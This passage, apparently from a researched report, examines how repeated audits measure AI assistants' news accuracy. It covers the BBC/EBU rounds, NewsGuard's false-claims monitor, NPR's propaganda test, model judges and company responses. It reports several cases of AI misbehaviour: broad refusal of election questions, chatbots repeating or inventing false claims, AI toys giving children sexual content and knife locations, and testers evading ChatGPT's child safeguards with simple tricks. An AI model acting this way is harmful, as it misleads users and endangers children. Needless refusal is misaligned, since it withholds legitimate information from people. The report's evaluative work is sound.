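Trick questions have an even larger effect. Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on straightforward questions scored 19% to 70% when the researchers added a false detail to the questions. If the EBU and BBC add the provocative questions they are considering, they will need to report those results separately, or the assistants will appear to have become much worse.

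The way a coalition adds up faults can also change the result. *NewsBench* shows this with two ways of counting the same false claims:

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim (%) | Average share of an answer's claims that were false (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9 | 0.85 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6 | 3.07 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1 | 4.30 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9 | 3.62 | 19.0 |

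Grok comes last on the first measure and Claude on the second. Longer answers have more chances to fail on the first measure. If every claim had a 3% chance of being false, an answer with 11 claims would contain at least one false claim 28% of the time, and an answer with 19 claims 44% of the time. The broadcasters' 45% is this kind of measure, so an assistant that started writing longer answers could do worse in the next round without becoming less reliable per sentence.

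Some changes to the rules are worth making. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines on types of source, agreement between experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82. A coalition that changes its rules can keep its rounds comparable by marking one round, or a sample of it, under both the old rules and the new. The second marking takes time, but the coalition needs it only in the round when the rules change.

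### Model judges

A model judge could make frequent rounds practical. Wilde and colleagues used model judges to grade about 12,500 answers for neutrality, factual accuracy and sources, which no coalition of newsrooms is likely to do by hand every month.

On average, good AI judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by AI models, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of humans agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which concerns AI-written literature surveys, reports a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.65 between judge and expert and 0.70 between experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with a human benchmark of 0.80 and placed 27 of them in its top tier.

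These averages can hide serious weaknesses. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis, combined the votes of three model judges. Their overall kappa with the human consensus was a respectable 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. A coalition would need to check each of its criteria separately, and might find that a judge can take over the scoring of sourcing but not of context.

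The choice of human benchmark also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates with experts of between 66% and 96% across 13 studies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so reporting only the first figure would make the judge look much better.

On news, the *NewsBench* judge was fairly good at assessing neutrality but weaker on facts, where it tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were either correct or reflected a real ambiguity.

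Syndicated news causes another kind of error. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that showing judges several copies of one report made them more likely to accept its claim. When a note explained that the copies were reprints of a single wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. The four judges tested were small or are now ageing, so newer ones may do better. But newspapers routinely reprint agency stories, so a judge that checks facts on the web will keep encountering copies.

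An audit can also raise suspicions of favouritism if it uses a model from one of the companies being tested. The factual judge in *NewsBench* ran on two OpenAI models, and OpenAI's product came first for factual accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for Suzgun and colleagues and then came first, though by less than a point, and they warn readers not to make much of so small a lead. Neither result proves favouritism, and OpenAI's lead in *NewsBench* is probably too large for favouritism to explain all of it. A coalition could largely avoid the suspicion by using judges from several companies and publishing their grades separately.

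A judge with the same error rates in every round still distorts the trend. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the true fault rate is 40%, the measured rate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 38%. If the true rate falls to 20%, the measured rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 24%. The measured rate falls by only 14 points when the true rate falls by 20. The direction of the trend is still correct, but it may not be if the coalition switches to a judge with different error rates.

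AI companies retire old models, so a coalition may have to replace its judge. It can avoid this by using a judge it can download and keep, as it can with all four of the judges that *Judge's Verdict* rates as most consistent with people. But an old judge may grade new kinds of answers badly, and the coalition will eventually want a better one. The new judge can then regrade the archived answers, which would be laborious for people but costs little with a model.

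The most sensible arrangement for now is probably to have a model grade every answer and people grade a random sample. The sample should include both answers the model passed and answers it flagged.

### Two indexes that changed their methods

No coalition audit of AI products has yet run long enough to run into all these problems, but two indexes that grade technology companies have run into several. Both grade companies on what they disclose rather than testing their products directly.

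Ranking Digital Rights is a nonprofit initiative that scores companies on their privacy and freedom of expression policies. Its *Year-on-year comparison 2019* states that it changed only two of its 35 indicators that year, so it could still compare companies' scores with those from the year before. The 2020 revision was much larger. Ranking Digital Rights (2023) explains that it had come to see surveillance-based business models as a threat in themselves, which its earlier standards had missed. It added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms, and set out the changes in a *Summary of Revisions* (2020).

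To compare 2020 with 2019, the initiative removed every new or revised indicator and scored companies on the rest. Its *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* reports that 22 of 24 companies made some progress on this basis, while Google and AT&T declined. Like anchor questions, this method allows a fair comparison but leaves out the subjects that made the revision necessary, in this case targeted advertising and algorithms.

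Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI reported the 2025 drop under the headline *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, although the article mentions that the criteria had changed.

The method changed both times, so neither movement is a clean trend. In 2024 the 100 indicators stayed the same, but the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this change. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some stricter.

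The list of companies changed too. Four companies graded for the first time in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they lowered it by around eight points, nearly half of the apparent fall from 2024.

Changes in what individual companies disclose are better evidence of decline than the index's average. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Readers can follow that comparison without knowing how the researchers calculate the total. The index also reports that its two scorers agreed 85% of the time in each of the first two editions and 89% in 2025, so erratic scoring is unlikely to explain much of the change.

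Its researchers had good reasons for each revision, as the field had changed a lot in two years. But scoring the returning companies on the old 100 indicators as well in 2025 would have let them measure the trend much more reliably. This would have required as many as 900 judgements on top of the 1,300 they made, a lot of extra work for a project that already took a year.

### What each round should publish

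For the next round to be comparable, a coalition needs to release or safely store:

- the exact wording of every question in every language, with the anchors marked and any secret questions lodged with a third party;
- the product, tier, settings, country and date for each answer;
- the answers themselves, with copies of the pages they cite;
- the scoring rules and the examples given to raters, plus the version and instructions of any model judge;
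- the counts for each question, product and member, including refusals;
- the results for answers that two people graded;
- a list of everything that changed since the last round, with separate results for the questions and members that stayed the same.

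## What repeated rounds show about improvement

The BBC is the only member of the broadcasters' coalition that has tested AI assistants twice. Its journalists graded 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025, and the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The BBC tested the same four assistants both times and gave them the same instruction to use BBC articles.

NewsGuard, which tests chatbots much more often, seems to have found the opposite. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Both results are weaker than they look, and most of the conflict between them comes from refusals and the choice of months.

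### How much of the BBC's fall could be chance

A different selection of questions might have given the BBC a different result. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two percentages treats every answer as independent:

standard error = √(0.51 × 0.49 / 362 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 237) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 8 points here) on either side of the result, so the true fall was probably between 6 and 22 points. Accuracy faults fell from 31% to 25%, and the same calculation gives a range from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 13. That range includes zero, so the BBC's data are not enough to establish that the assistants became more accurate overall.

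The answers were not really independent, because the BBC put each question to four assistants. A hard question can defeat all four, and then the four bad answers tell us little more than one would. If the assistants always passed or failed together, the 237 answers would be worth only about 59. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the width of the interval by:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question, about four, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). A ρ of 0.2 widens each interval by about a quarter.

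| BBC answers with a significant issue | Dec 2024 | May–June 2025 | Fall in points | 95% interval if answers are independent | 95% interval if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% | 14 | 6 to 22 | 4 to 24 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6 | −1 to 13 | −3 to 15 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 9 | 3 to 15 | 1 to 17 |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% | 9 | 5 to 13 | 4 to 14 |

The EBU and BBC do not publish a value for ρ. In their cross-country results, the gap between easy and hard questions implies a value below 0.1. ρ could be higher in the BBC's data, because one journalist may have graded all four answers to a question. But the overall fall would still be distinguishable from zero unless ρ was above about 0.7, and a value that high is hard to believe. The fall in context faults would stop being distinguishable from zero at a lower value, about 0.4.

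### Gemini caught up

Much of the improvement came from Gemini, whose rate of accuracy faults fell from 46% to 25% and rate of context faults from 36% to 5%. Because Gemini supplied about a quarter of the answers, these changes alone would have lowered the overall accuracy fault rate by about 5 points and the context fault rate by about 8, which is nearly all of the fall in each.

Copilot also became more accurate, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. By the second round, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 20% to 29% of their answers to the BBC. Gemini, which had been the weakest, had improved to about the same level as the others. That benefits people who use Gemini, but it is not progress across the industry.

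The pattern was reversed for sourcing. The rate of problems fell to between 10% and 15% for the other three assistants, with Copilot's falling furthest, from 27%. Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

One of the firmest improvements in the BBC's data is in direct links to sources, which can be checked without a journalist's judgement. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 in the first round, most of them from Gemini, to one in the second. This improvement evidently did not extend to every broadcaster, since 42% of Gemini's answers across the whole coalition still had no direct link.

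### What else changed between the BBC's rounds

The intervals allow only for chance. They take no account of changes in the test itself, of which there were several.

| Change | Likely effect on the measured improvement |
|---|---|
| Free versions replaced ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro | Makes it look smaller |
| Fewer questions about fast-moving stories | Makes it look larger |
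| Core questions on subjects that many broadcasters had covered | Makes it look larger |
| Extra questions chosen by the BBC | Unclear |
| Refusals fell from 13 to 1 | Makes it look slightly smaller |
| Five criteria replaced seven | May make it look slightly larger |

Companies tend to keep their better models and higher limits for paying customers, so moving from paid to free products probably made the second test harder, though by how much is unknown.

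The new questions probably made the test easier. In the cross-country study, 47% of answers about the death toll in Myanmar had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 16% to 18% for slower-moving stories such as why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits. To explain the BBC's whole 14-point fall, nearly half the questions would have had to change from fast-moving stories to slower ones. That is unlikely, but changing a fifth of them would account for 6 points.

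ChatGPT provides a rough check on all this, because the paid version in the first round and the free version in the second both ran on a model called GPT-4o. Its accuracy did not improve. If the second set of questions had been much easier, ChatGPT should have done better, unless the free version was worse by a similar amount. (OpenAI may also have altered the model without changing its name.)

The refusals make little difference to the overall figures. Counting every refusal as a failure would change them to about 53% and 37%, making the fall one or two percentage points larger. Twelve of the 13 refusals in the first round came from Gemini.

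The effect of the criteria is less clear. The EBU and BBC compared only measures that both rounds had taken in similar ways, but their 51% for the first round matches the figure the BBC originally published. If nobody recalculated it, first-round answers were judged on two more criteria than second-round answers. Most answers that failed on those two would probably have failed on another criterion too, so the effect should be small.

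The two largest changes push in opposite directions, so 14 points is still a reasonable central estimate. The uncertainty around it is wider than any interval in the table.

### Why 51% and 45% do not make a trend

The two most quoted figures from the broadcasters' work are the BBC's 51% and the coalition's 45%. Comparing them suggests an improvement of 6 points, less than half the improvement the BBC found in its own answers.

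But the 45% includes 21 broadcasters with no earlier result. In spring 2025 the coalition's rate was 8 points higher than the BBC's 37%. With the same gap in December 2024, the coalition would have started at about 59% and also improved by 14 points. The gap might just as easily have been zero or 15 points. Nobody tested the other broadcasters' questions in 2024, so the coalition's trend is unknown.

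Anyone who wants to describe change should use 51% and 37%, and anyone who wants to describe the whole coalition has only the 45%.

### NewsGuard's false-claims test

NewsGuard began its series in July 2024. The series is the work of one company, not a coalition, but it has had many more rounds than any coalition's audits.

In each round of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and ask every chatbot about each claim in three ways. One prompt is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one comes from a user trying to produce misinformation, so ten chatbots give 300 answers. The analysts record whether each answer debunks the claim, repeats it or declines to respond. An answer that repeats the claim with only a note of caution counts as repeating it.

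A third of the prompts are deliberate attempts to get a bad answer, so the results do not show the error rate that an ordinary user would meet. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in high failure rates, because it sells data that AI companies can use to improve their products.

The "nearly doubles" headline uses correct figures but doesn't account for refusals. In NewsGuard's August 2024 monitor, chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of cases, debunked it in 51% and gave no response in 31%. A year later they responded every time and repeated the claim in 35% of cases. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. This 9-point rise is about half the headline increase of 17 points.

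Dropping the refusals only partly solves the problem, because the chatbots may have declined the questions they were most likely to get wrong. The two years would have equal rates of false answers if the chatbots had answered the questions they declined and given false answers to about 55% of them, twice their rate on the questions they did answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. Refusals therefore probably depended on a question's subject as well as its difficulty, which is a reason to doubt that the rate would have been that high.

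NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as well as false answers. This rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year, while the rate of false answers alone, calculated from the same answers, nearly doubled. Which rate is the better measure depends on how bad a refusal is. A refusal is much better than a false answer for someone who would otherwise have believed a hoax, but it may not be for someone who then looks for an answer on social media.

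### August to August, or July to July

The choice of month matters even more than the refusals. Each row of the table is one edition of NewsGuard's monitor, and the last column excludes cases where the chatbot declined to respond.

| Edition | Repeated the claim (%) | No response (%) | Debunked (%) | False share of answered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
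| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 23 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 54 | 31 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 56 | 32 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 58 | 35 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 58 | 33 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

From July 2024 to July 2025, false answers fell from 30% to 20%, and the false share of answered questions halved. Had NewsGuard published its anniversary report a month earlier, it could have reported that performance had improved rather than worsened.

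The jump from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025 is nearly as large as the rise over the whole year. The August report left out DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot included in July, but this cannot explain the jump. Even if DeepSeek had made no mistakes in July, the other ten products would have averaged only 22%.

The claims are a more likely cause. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that chatbots did well that month because there were fewer fast-moving events. In June, news had spread faster than chatbots could find fact checks of it. One of June's false claims was that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard notes that reputable outlets, including the *Telegraph*, had repeated it, so a chatbot that relied on established newspapers could still have been misled.

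NewsGuard chooses new claims for each round so that it can test them while they are spreading. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone repeating a test weeks later will probably get different answers. Using new claims is a sensible way to monitor current misinformation, but without some questions repeated in every round, readers cannot tell whether a worse score means that the chatbot got worse or that the month's claims were harder.

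Ten claims is also a very small sample. Each has about 30 answers, and if answers to the same claim are even slightly correlated, the interval around a result becomes much wider. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the 9-point rise among answered questions has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

Averaging several months is more reliable than comparing two. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the average share of false answers was the same, 31%, in the five 2024 editions in the table and the four from 2025.

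The change was in how often the chatbots answered. Their average non-response rate fell by 17 percentage points between the two groups of editions. Debunks rose by about 12 points and false claims by about 5, so the chatbots gave more than two extra correct answers for every extra false one. These averages omit some months, but they still describe the year better than a comparison of two Augusts.

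Results for single chatbots are weaker evidence still, because each is based on 30 answers per round. Axios reports that Gemini's false answers rose from 7% to 17%, or from two answers to five. Claude's rate stayed the same. Euronews (2025) reports that the rate for Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also stayed the same, at 37%.

### The figures for 2026

NewsGuard now publishes its monitor quarterly. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, compared with 35% in August 2025 and 18% in August 2024. Because the latest rate is well within the range of earlier results, it is not evidence of a change in either direction.

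NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May 2026, but the public page for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate. Readers have to submit their contact details to get the full report.

Two other NewsGuard tests from the summer of 2026 might fill the gap. In July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. In August, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported failure rates of 24% for ten Western chatbots and 53% for seven Chinese ones.

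The two figures of 24% measure different things. The first counts false claims repeated in response to typical user prompts, and the second counts every failure to debunk, including refusals. Refusals were the main reason for the Chinese chatbots' poor result. Neither figure continues the main series, because every claim in both tests favoured China.

### Chatbots against search engines

According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), its propaganda test with NewsGuard used 30 questions about 15 false narratives. Each narrative had one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. The testers collected the chatbots' answers and the search results in mid-July 2026.

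The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they left the narrative unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 results pages (15%) for the search engines.

That lead is uncertain. If every result were independent, the uncertainty interval for the 8-point gap would run from about 1 to 16 points. But all 300 results concern the same 15 narratives, so the true interval is wider and may well include zero. The four search engines also included Yandex, which is Russian. If Yandex produced many of the 18 failures, the search engines that most people use could be about as good as the chatbots.

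NPR's failure rates also depend on its definitions. A search page failed only if all the relevant links on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with nine misleading links and one fact check would pass. NPR sorted chatbot answers into debunks, complete failures and a "muddled" group in between. The 12 failures appear to leave out the muddled answers, which must have numbered about 33. Counting those as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%.

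Meta AI gave a muddled answer when NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did say that it could find no official confirmation, which would have given readers some warning, but only in the sixth paragraph.

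The results suggest that chatbots were less likely than search engines to leave users with only the false story. The test does not establish that chatbots were better at giving users a clear and correct account, because a page of links does not give an account of its own. Google's AI summaries above search results did much better than Bing's.

This test is also no evidence that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's January round. NPR and NewsGuard tested only the six most popular chatbots and left out the prompts from users trying to produce misinformation. Some of the narratives had been circulating since December 2025, so fact-checkers had months to respond. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which AI models rejected 93% of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest.

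However, publishing a fact check does not always improve chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after publishing fact checks on them, and several models gave misinformation both times.

### A retest after the release of GPT-5

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how ChatGPT responded to requests about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, using the GPT-4o model. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so CCDH tested the same topics again on the new model.

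In a presentation for the CCDH, Kaun (2026) reports that 53% of GPT-5's answers contained harmful content, compared with 43% for the older model. GPT-5 also offered follow-up prompts in 99% of cases, up from 9%.

The presentation does not give the number of answers in the retest. With fewer than about 190 answers from each model, a 10-point gap could be due to chance, although a smaller sample would be more informative if both models received the same prompts. The change in follow-up prompts is far too large to be due to chance.

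OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 with an approach it calls "safe completions", in which the model tries to give a safe and useful answer to a sensitive request where it might previously have refused. This approach produces more partial answers, and graders have to decide how much information makes one harmful. A grader who thinks any practical detail is too much will conclude that the product has become worse, while one who gives credit for warnings and offers of help may not. A good way to settle the disagreement would be to have clinicians with no link to either organisation grade a shared sample.

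The CCDH wants stricter regulation of chatbots, and its harmful-content figure supports that case, but its quick retest is still a useful model for coalitions. After a new version was released with a specific safety claim, this outside group checked whether answers on the most sensitive subjects had improved and found that, by its measure, they had not.

### Elections

Elections are an obvious subject for repeated audits because voters need correct answers by a fixed date. The most detailed recent results come from Forum AI's *NewsBench* and provide a baseline for later audits. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The average across all subjects in *NewsBench* was about 29%. Grok was the worst on elections, with errors in nearly 52% of its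 answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A later round should not rely on that figure to measure improvement, because a chatbot could make far fewer factual errors and still have almost as many answers fail for bias or choice of sources.

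Refusals would distort the comparison most if auditors repeated an election test from 2024. Chatbots that declined most political questions that year now answer them, so the number of wrong answers could rise even if their answers had become more reliable. The auditors would need to report refusals separately, as NewsGuard did, and ideally record whether each refusal directed the voter to an official source.

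Questions about voting procedures would be better to repeat in each round than questions about candidates, because the rules on who can vote and what identification they need change less often. Full Fact included a question on voter ID among the 22 in its first report. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods on its more sensitive civic questions, but several gave rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact's later reports may show whether this improves.

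### Which changes are real, and for which products

The BBC and NewsGuard series overlap for about half a year, and both are consistent with little change in the assistants' factual accuracy over that period. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the share of answered questions that received false answers in NewsGuard's audits rose from 32% to 33%, and the debunk rate rose from 56% to 58%. Over roughly the same months, the BBC found a small improvement in accuracy that could be due to chance.

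The larger gains the BBC found were in how assistants presented answers. They linked to their sources, gave more context and were less likely to present opinion as fact. NewsGuard's scoring barely measures these things, so it could not have detected the improvement. The gains in links and in separating opinion from fact are well supported for the BBC's questions in English. The gain in context is probably real but came mostly from Gemini.

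The fall in refusals is the best-supported finding, because two organisations found it using different questions and the refusals NewsGuard recorded declined over many rounds. This change has helped some users and misled others. The doubling of false claims, however, mostly results from this change and from which months NewsGuard compared.

None of this is direct evidence about the assistants of late 2026. The BBC's second round dates from spring 2025, and the most recent version of ChatGPT named in NewsGuard's series is 5.2. NPR's test from July 2026 is more recent, but it was a single round and covered only propaganda.

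Extending the earlier trends would also be a mistake. Gemini's accuracy improved largely because it caught up with its rivals, a gain it can't repeat. Refusals in NewsGuard's test had reached zero by August 2025, so they can't fall further. NewsGuard's results should at least be easier to interpret, because its false-claim rate and its broader failure rate will be the same as long as chatbots keep answering every question.

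## How AI companies respond

Gemini's answers to the BBC improved between December 2024 and spring 2025, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the BBC's criticism contributed. Google released new models during those months and would have done so anyway. Companies' words and actions after an audit are easier to establish, and they range from a polite statement to a lawsuit.

### General statements

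After the BBC published its first results in February 2025, Microsoft said that Copilot draws on Bing search data and gives users links to check. "We encourage people to verify the accuracy of content," it added, according to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*. Microsoft did not dispute the findings in this reply or promise any particular change.

In a statement to the BBC, OpenAI said "We support publishers and creators" and cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users. DW reprinted the statement eight months later, in October 2025, when the EBU and BBC published their larger study.

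Reuters also asked the companies about the October findings. Its story, as published by The Express Tribune (2025), gives only their earlier positions. Google had said on its website that it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had talked about hallucinations in general. The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* adds that Perplexity advertises 93.9% factual accuracy for its "Deep Research" mode. The broadcasters tested Perplexity's free default version, so that figure could be correct without bearing on their findings.

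### Correcting the answers in the report

In 2023 a small coalition tested Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, on elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, worked with AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, and two Swiss broadcasters. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics reported in *Generative AI and elections* (2023) that a third of the answers contained factual errors.

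Before releasing its first findings that October, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied, in the translation given in AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*, "Recently, we corrected some of the answers the report cites." It also recommended using a more precise mode, although Bing Chat's home page still defaulted to "Balanced" mode.

About a month later, the two groups ran the six prompts again, at least twice each, along with some that Microsoft had not seen.

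| Subject of the prompt sent to Microsoft | Result of the retest |
|---|---|
| Polls in Bavaria | Correct in two answers |
| A scandal involving the politician Hubert Aiwanger | Short, correct answers |
| Telegram channels about the Swiss elections | Refused, in English, to answer a question in German |
| Swiss candidates and their cantons | Still wrong |
| Corruption allegations against a candidate | Invented a story in two of three answers |
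| News about the Hesse election | No result given |

The Telegram result was an improvement, because three of the four channels Bing Chat had recommended earlier were extremist or leaned towards extremism. Its earlier answers on the Aiwanger scandal had also wrongly described a leaflet about Covid vaccines, when the scandal concerned an antisemitic leaflet from his schooldays.

Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's director, had already complained that Microsoft corrected only the answers to questions it had received. The retest mostly supports his complaint. But Bing Chat also refused to answer a question about Aiwanger that Microsoft had never seen, so at least one change went slightly beyond those questions.

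The retest was too small to justify the report's heading, "Microsoft seems unable to fix the problem". Bing Chat's answers varied widely from day to day. A chatbot that is right half the time will give two right answers in a row a quarter of the time, so even the apparent correction to the polls could be luck. Publication had also changed what Bing Chat could find. In one set of retest answers about corruption, it repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's failings.

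In response to the final report that December, Microsoft said it was "continuing to address issues" before the 2024 elections. WIRED (2023) tried the researchers' prompts and reproduced many of the bad answers.

### A broader change, and a dispute over method

By the summer of 2024 the companies had gone further and set their chatbots to refuse many questions about elections. That August, AlgorithmWatch and a different partner, CASM Technology, collected 107,021 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about three more German state elections. Marsh (2024) reports in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* that safeguards had improved in every case except GPT 3.5, an older OpenAI model, but that false answers still got through.

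Marsh suggests that earlier investigations, including the one of Bing Chat, might have nudged AI companies into making their pledge on election content in Munich in early 2024. This is plausible, but politicians and journalists were also pressing the companies in a year with many elections. The chatbots' refusals to answer seem to have been temporary, since by August 2025 NewsGuard's testers were getting an answer to every question.

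Google disputed AlgorithmWatch's use of Gemini's API, a connection meant for programmers, to collect the answers. Most people use the app or website, where Google said it could not reproduce them. Google also said that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in its own tests. This is a good objection because the block is part of the deployed product and the API may not include it. AlgorithmWatch could have largely answered it by typing a few hundred of its questions into the app. OpenAI did not reply to AlgorithmWatch.

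When a company announces a specific safeguard, outsiders can check whether it works. OpenAI had promised to notify parents if a child using ChatGPT appeared to be in crisis. In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, apparently the CCDH under a new name, reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all of the center's tests with simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) also reports that the share of harmful answers rose to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. The missing notifications are clearer evidence of failure than that percentage, because whether a parent received a message is a yes-or-no question.

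### Cutting off a customer

The quickest documented response followed PIRG's toy tests in November 2025. Kumma, a $99 talking bear made by FoloToy and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had discussed sexual fetishes with the researchers and told them where to find knives.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," it said in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, adding that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, it then stopped selling all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit".

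The audit took about a week. FoloToy put Kumma back on sale that same month, and Futurism found OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models among the options on the bear's web portal. OpenAI therefore appeared to have lifted its suspension, but neither company confirmed this. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* notes conflicting reports about which model the bear was using.

Harding reports that PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks. In PIRG's November 2026 tests, it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time.

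Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but a year later the bunny again gave PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice. FoloToy had temporarily lost its supplier and its sales, while Alilo had apparently only made a promise. Commercial pressure may therefore work better than bad publicity, but with only two toys to compare, FoloToy could just as well have had better engineers or moved to a better model.

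Suspending one developer also did not solve the wider problem. In March 2026 PIRG reported finding more than 20 children's toys that ran on ChatGPT, despite OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT is not suitable for young children. Da Costa writes in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in only 15 minutes.

### When the shops act

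Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys PIRG criticised in its latest report. On 23 November, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children altogether. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law and supports "appropriate guardrails".

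By 2 December, Amazon was removing most children's toys with chatbots (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). It now said that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements".

PIRG's tests clearly contributed, but so did tests by NBC News, the groups' letter and new state laws. California had passed a temporary ban on such toys in September, and New York's governor signed a similar one the day after the letter. Amazon would have had to stop some of these sales within weeks anyway.

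The removals were also indiscriminate. PIRG had found that the Miko 3 robot was less likely than before to protest when a child ended a conversation, and that its chatbot could now be turned off. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, quotes Miko's claim that PIRG credited it with "the most consistent safety guardrails". Yet Miko's toys also disappeared from Amazon. Removing even improved toys may be the right policy if, as some campaigners argue, young children should not have AI companions at all. But manufacturers have less reason to fix the faults that testers find if they lose their listings either way.

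### Talks, and Facts In : Facts Out

The broadcasters have asked for negotiations. In May 2025 the EBU (2025) and WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers, put five requests to AI companies:

- get permission before using news content;
- recognise its value fairly;
- show users the original source;
- draw on a wide range of news media;
- enter a formal dialogue with news organisations about standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

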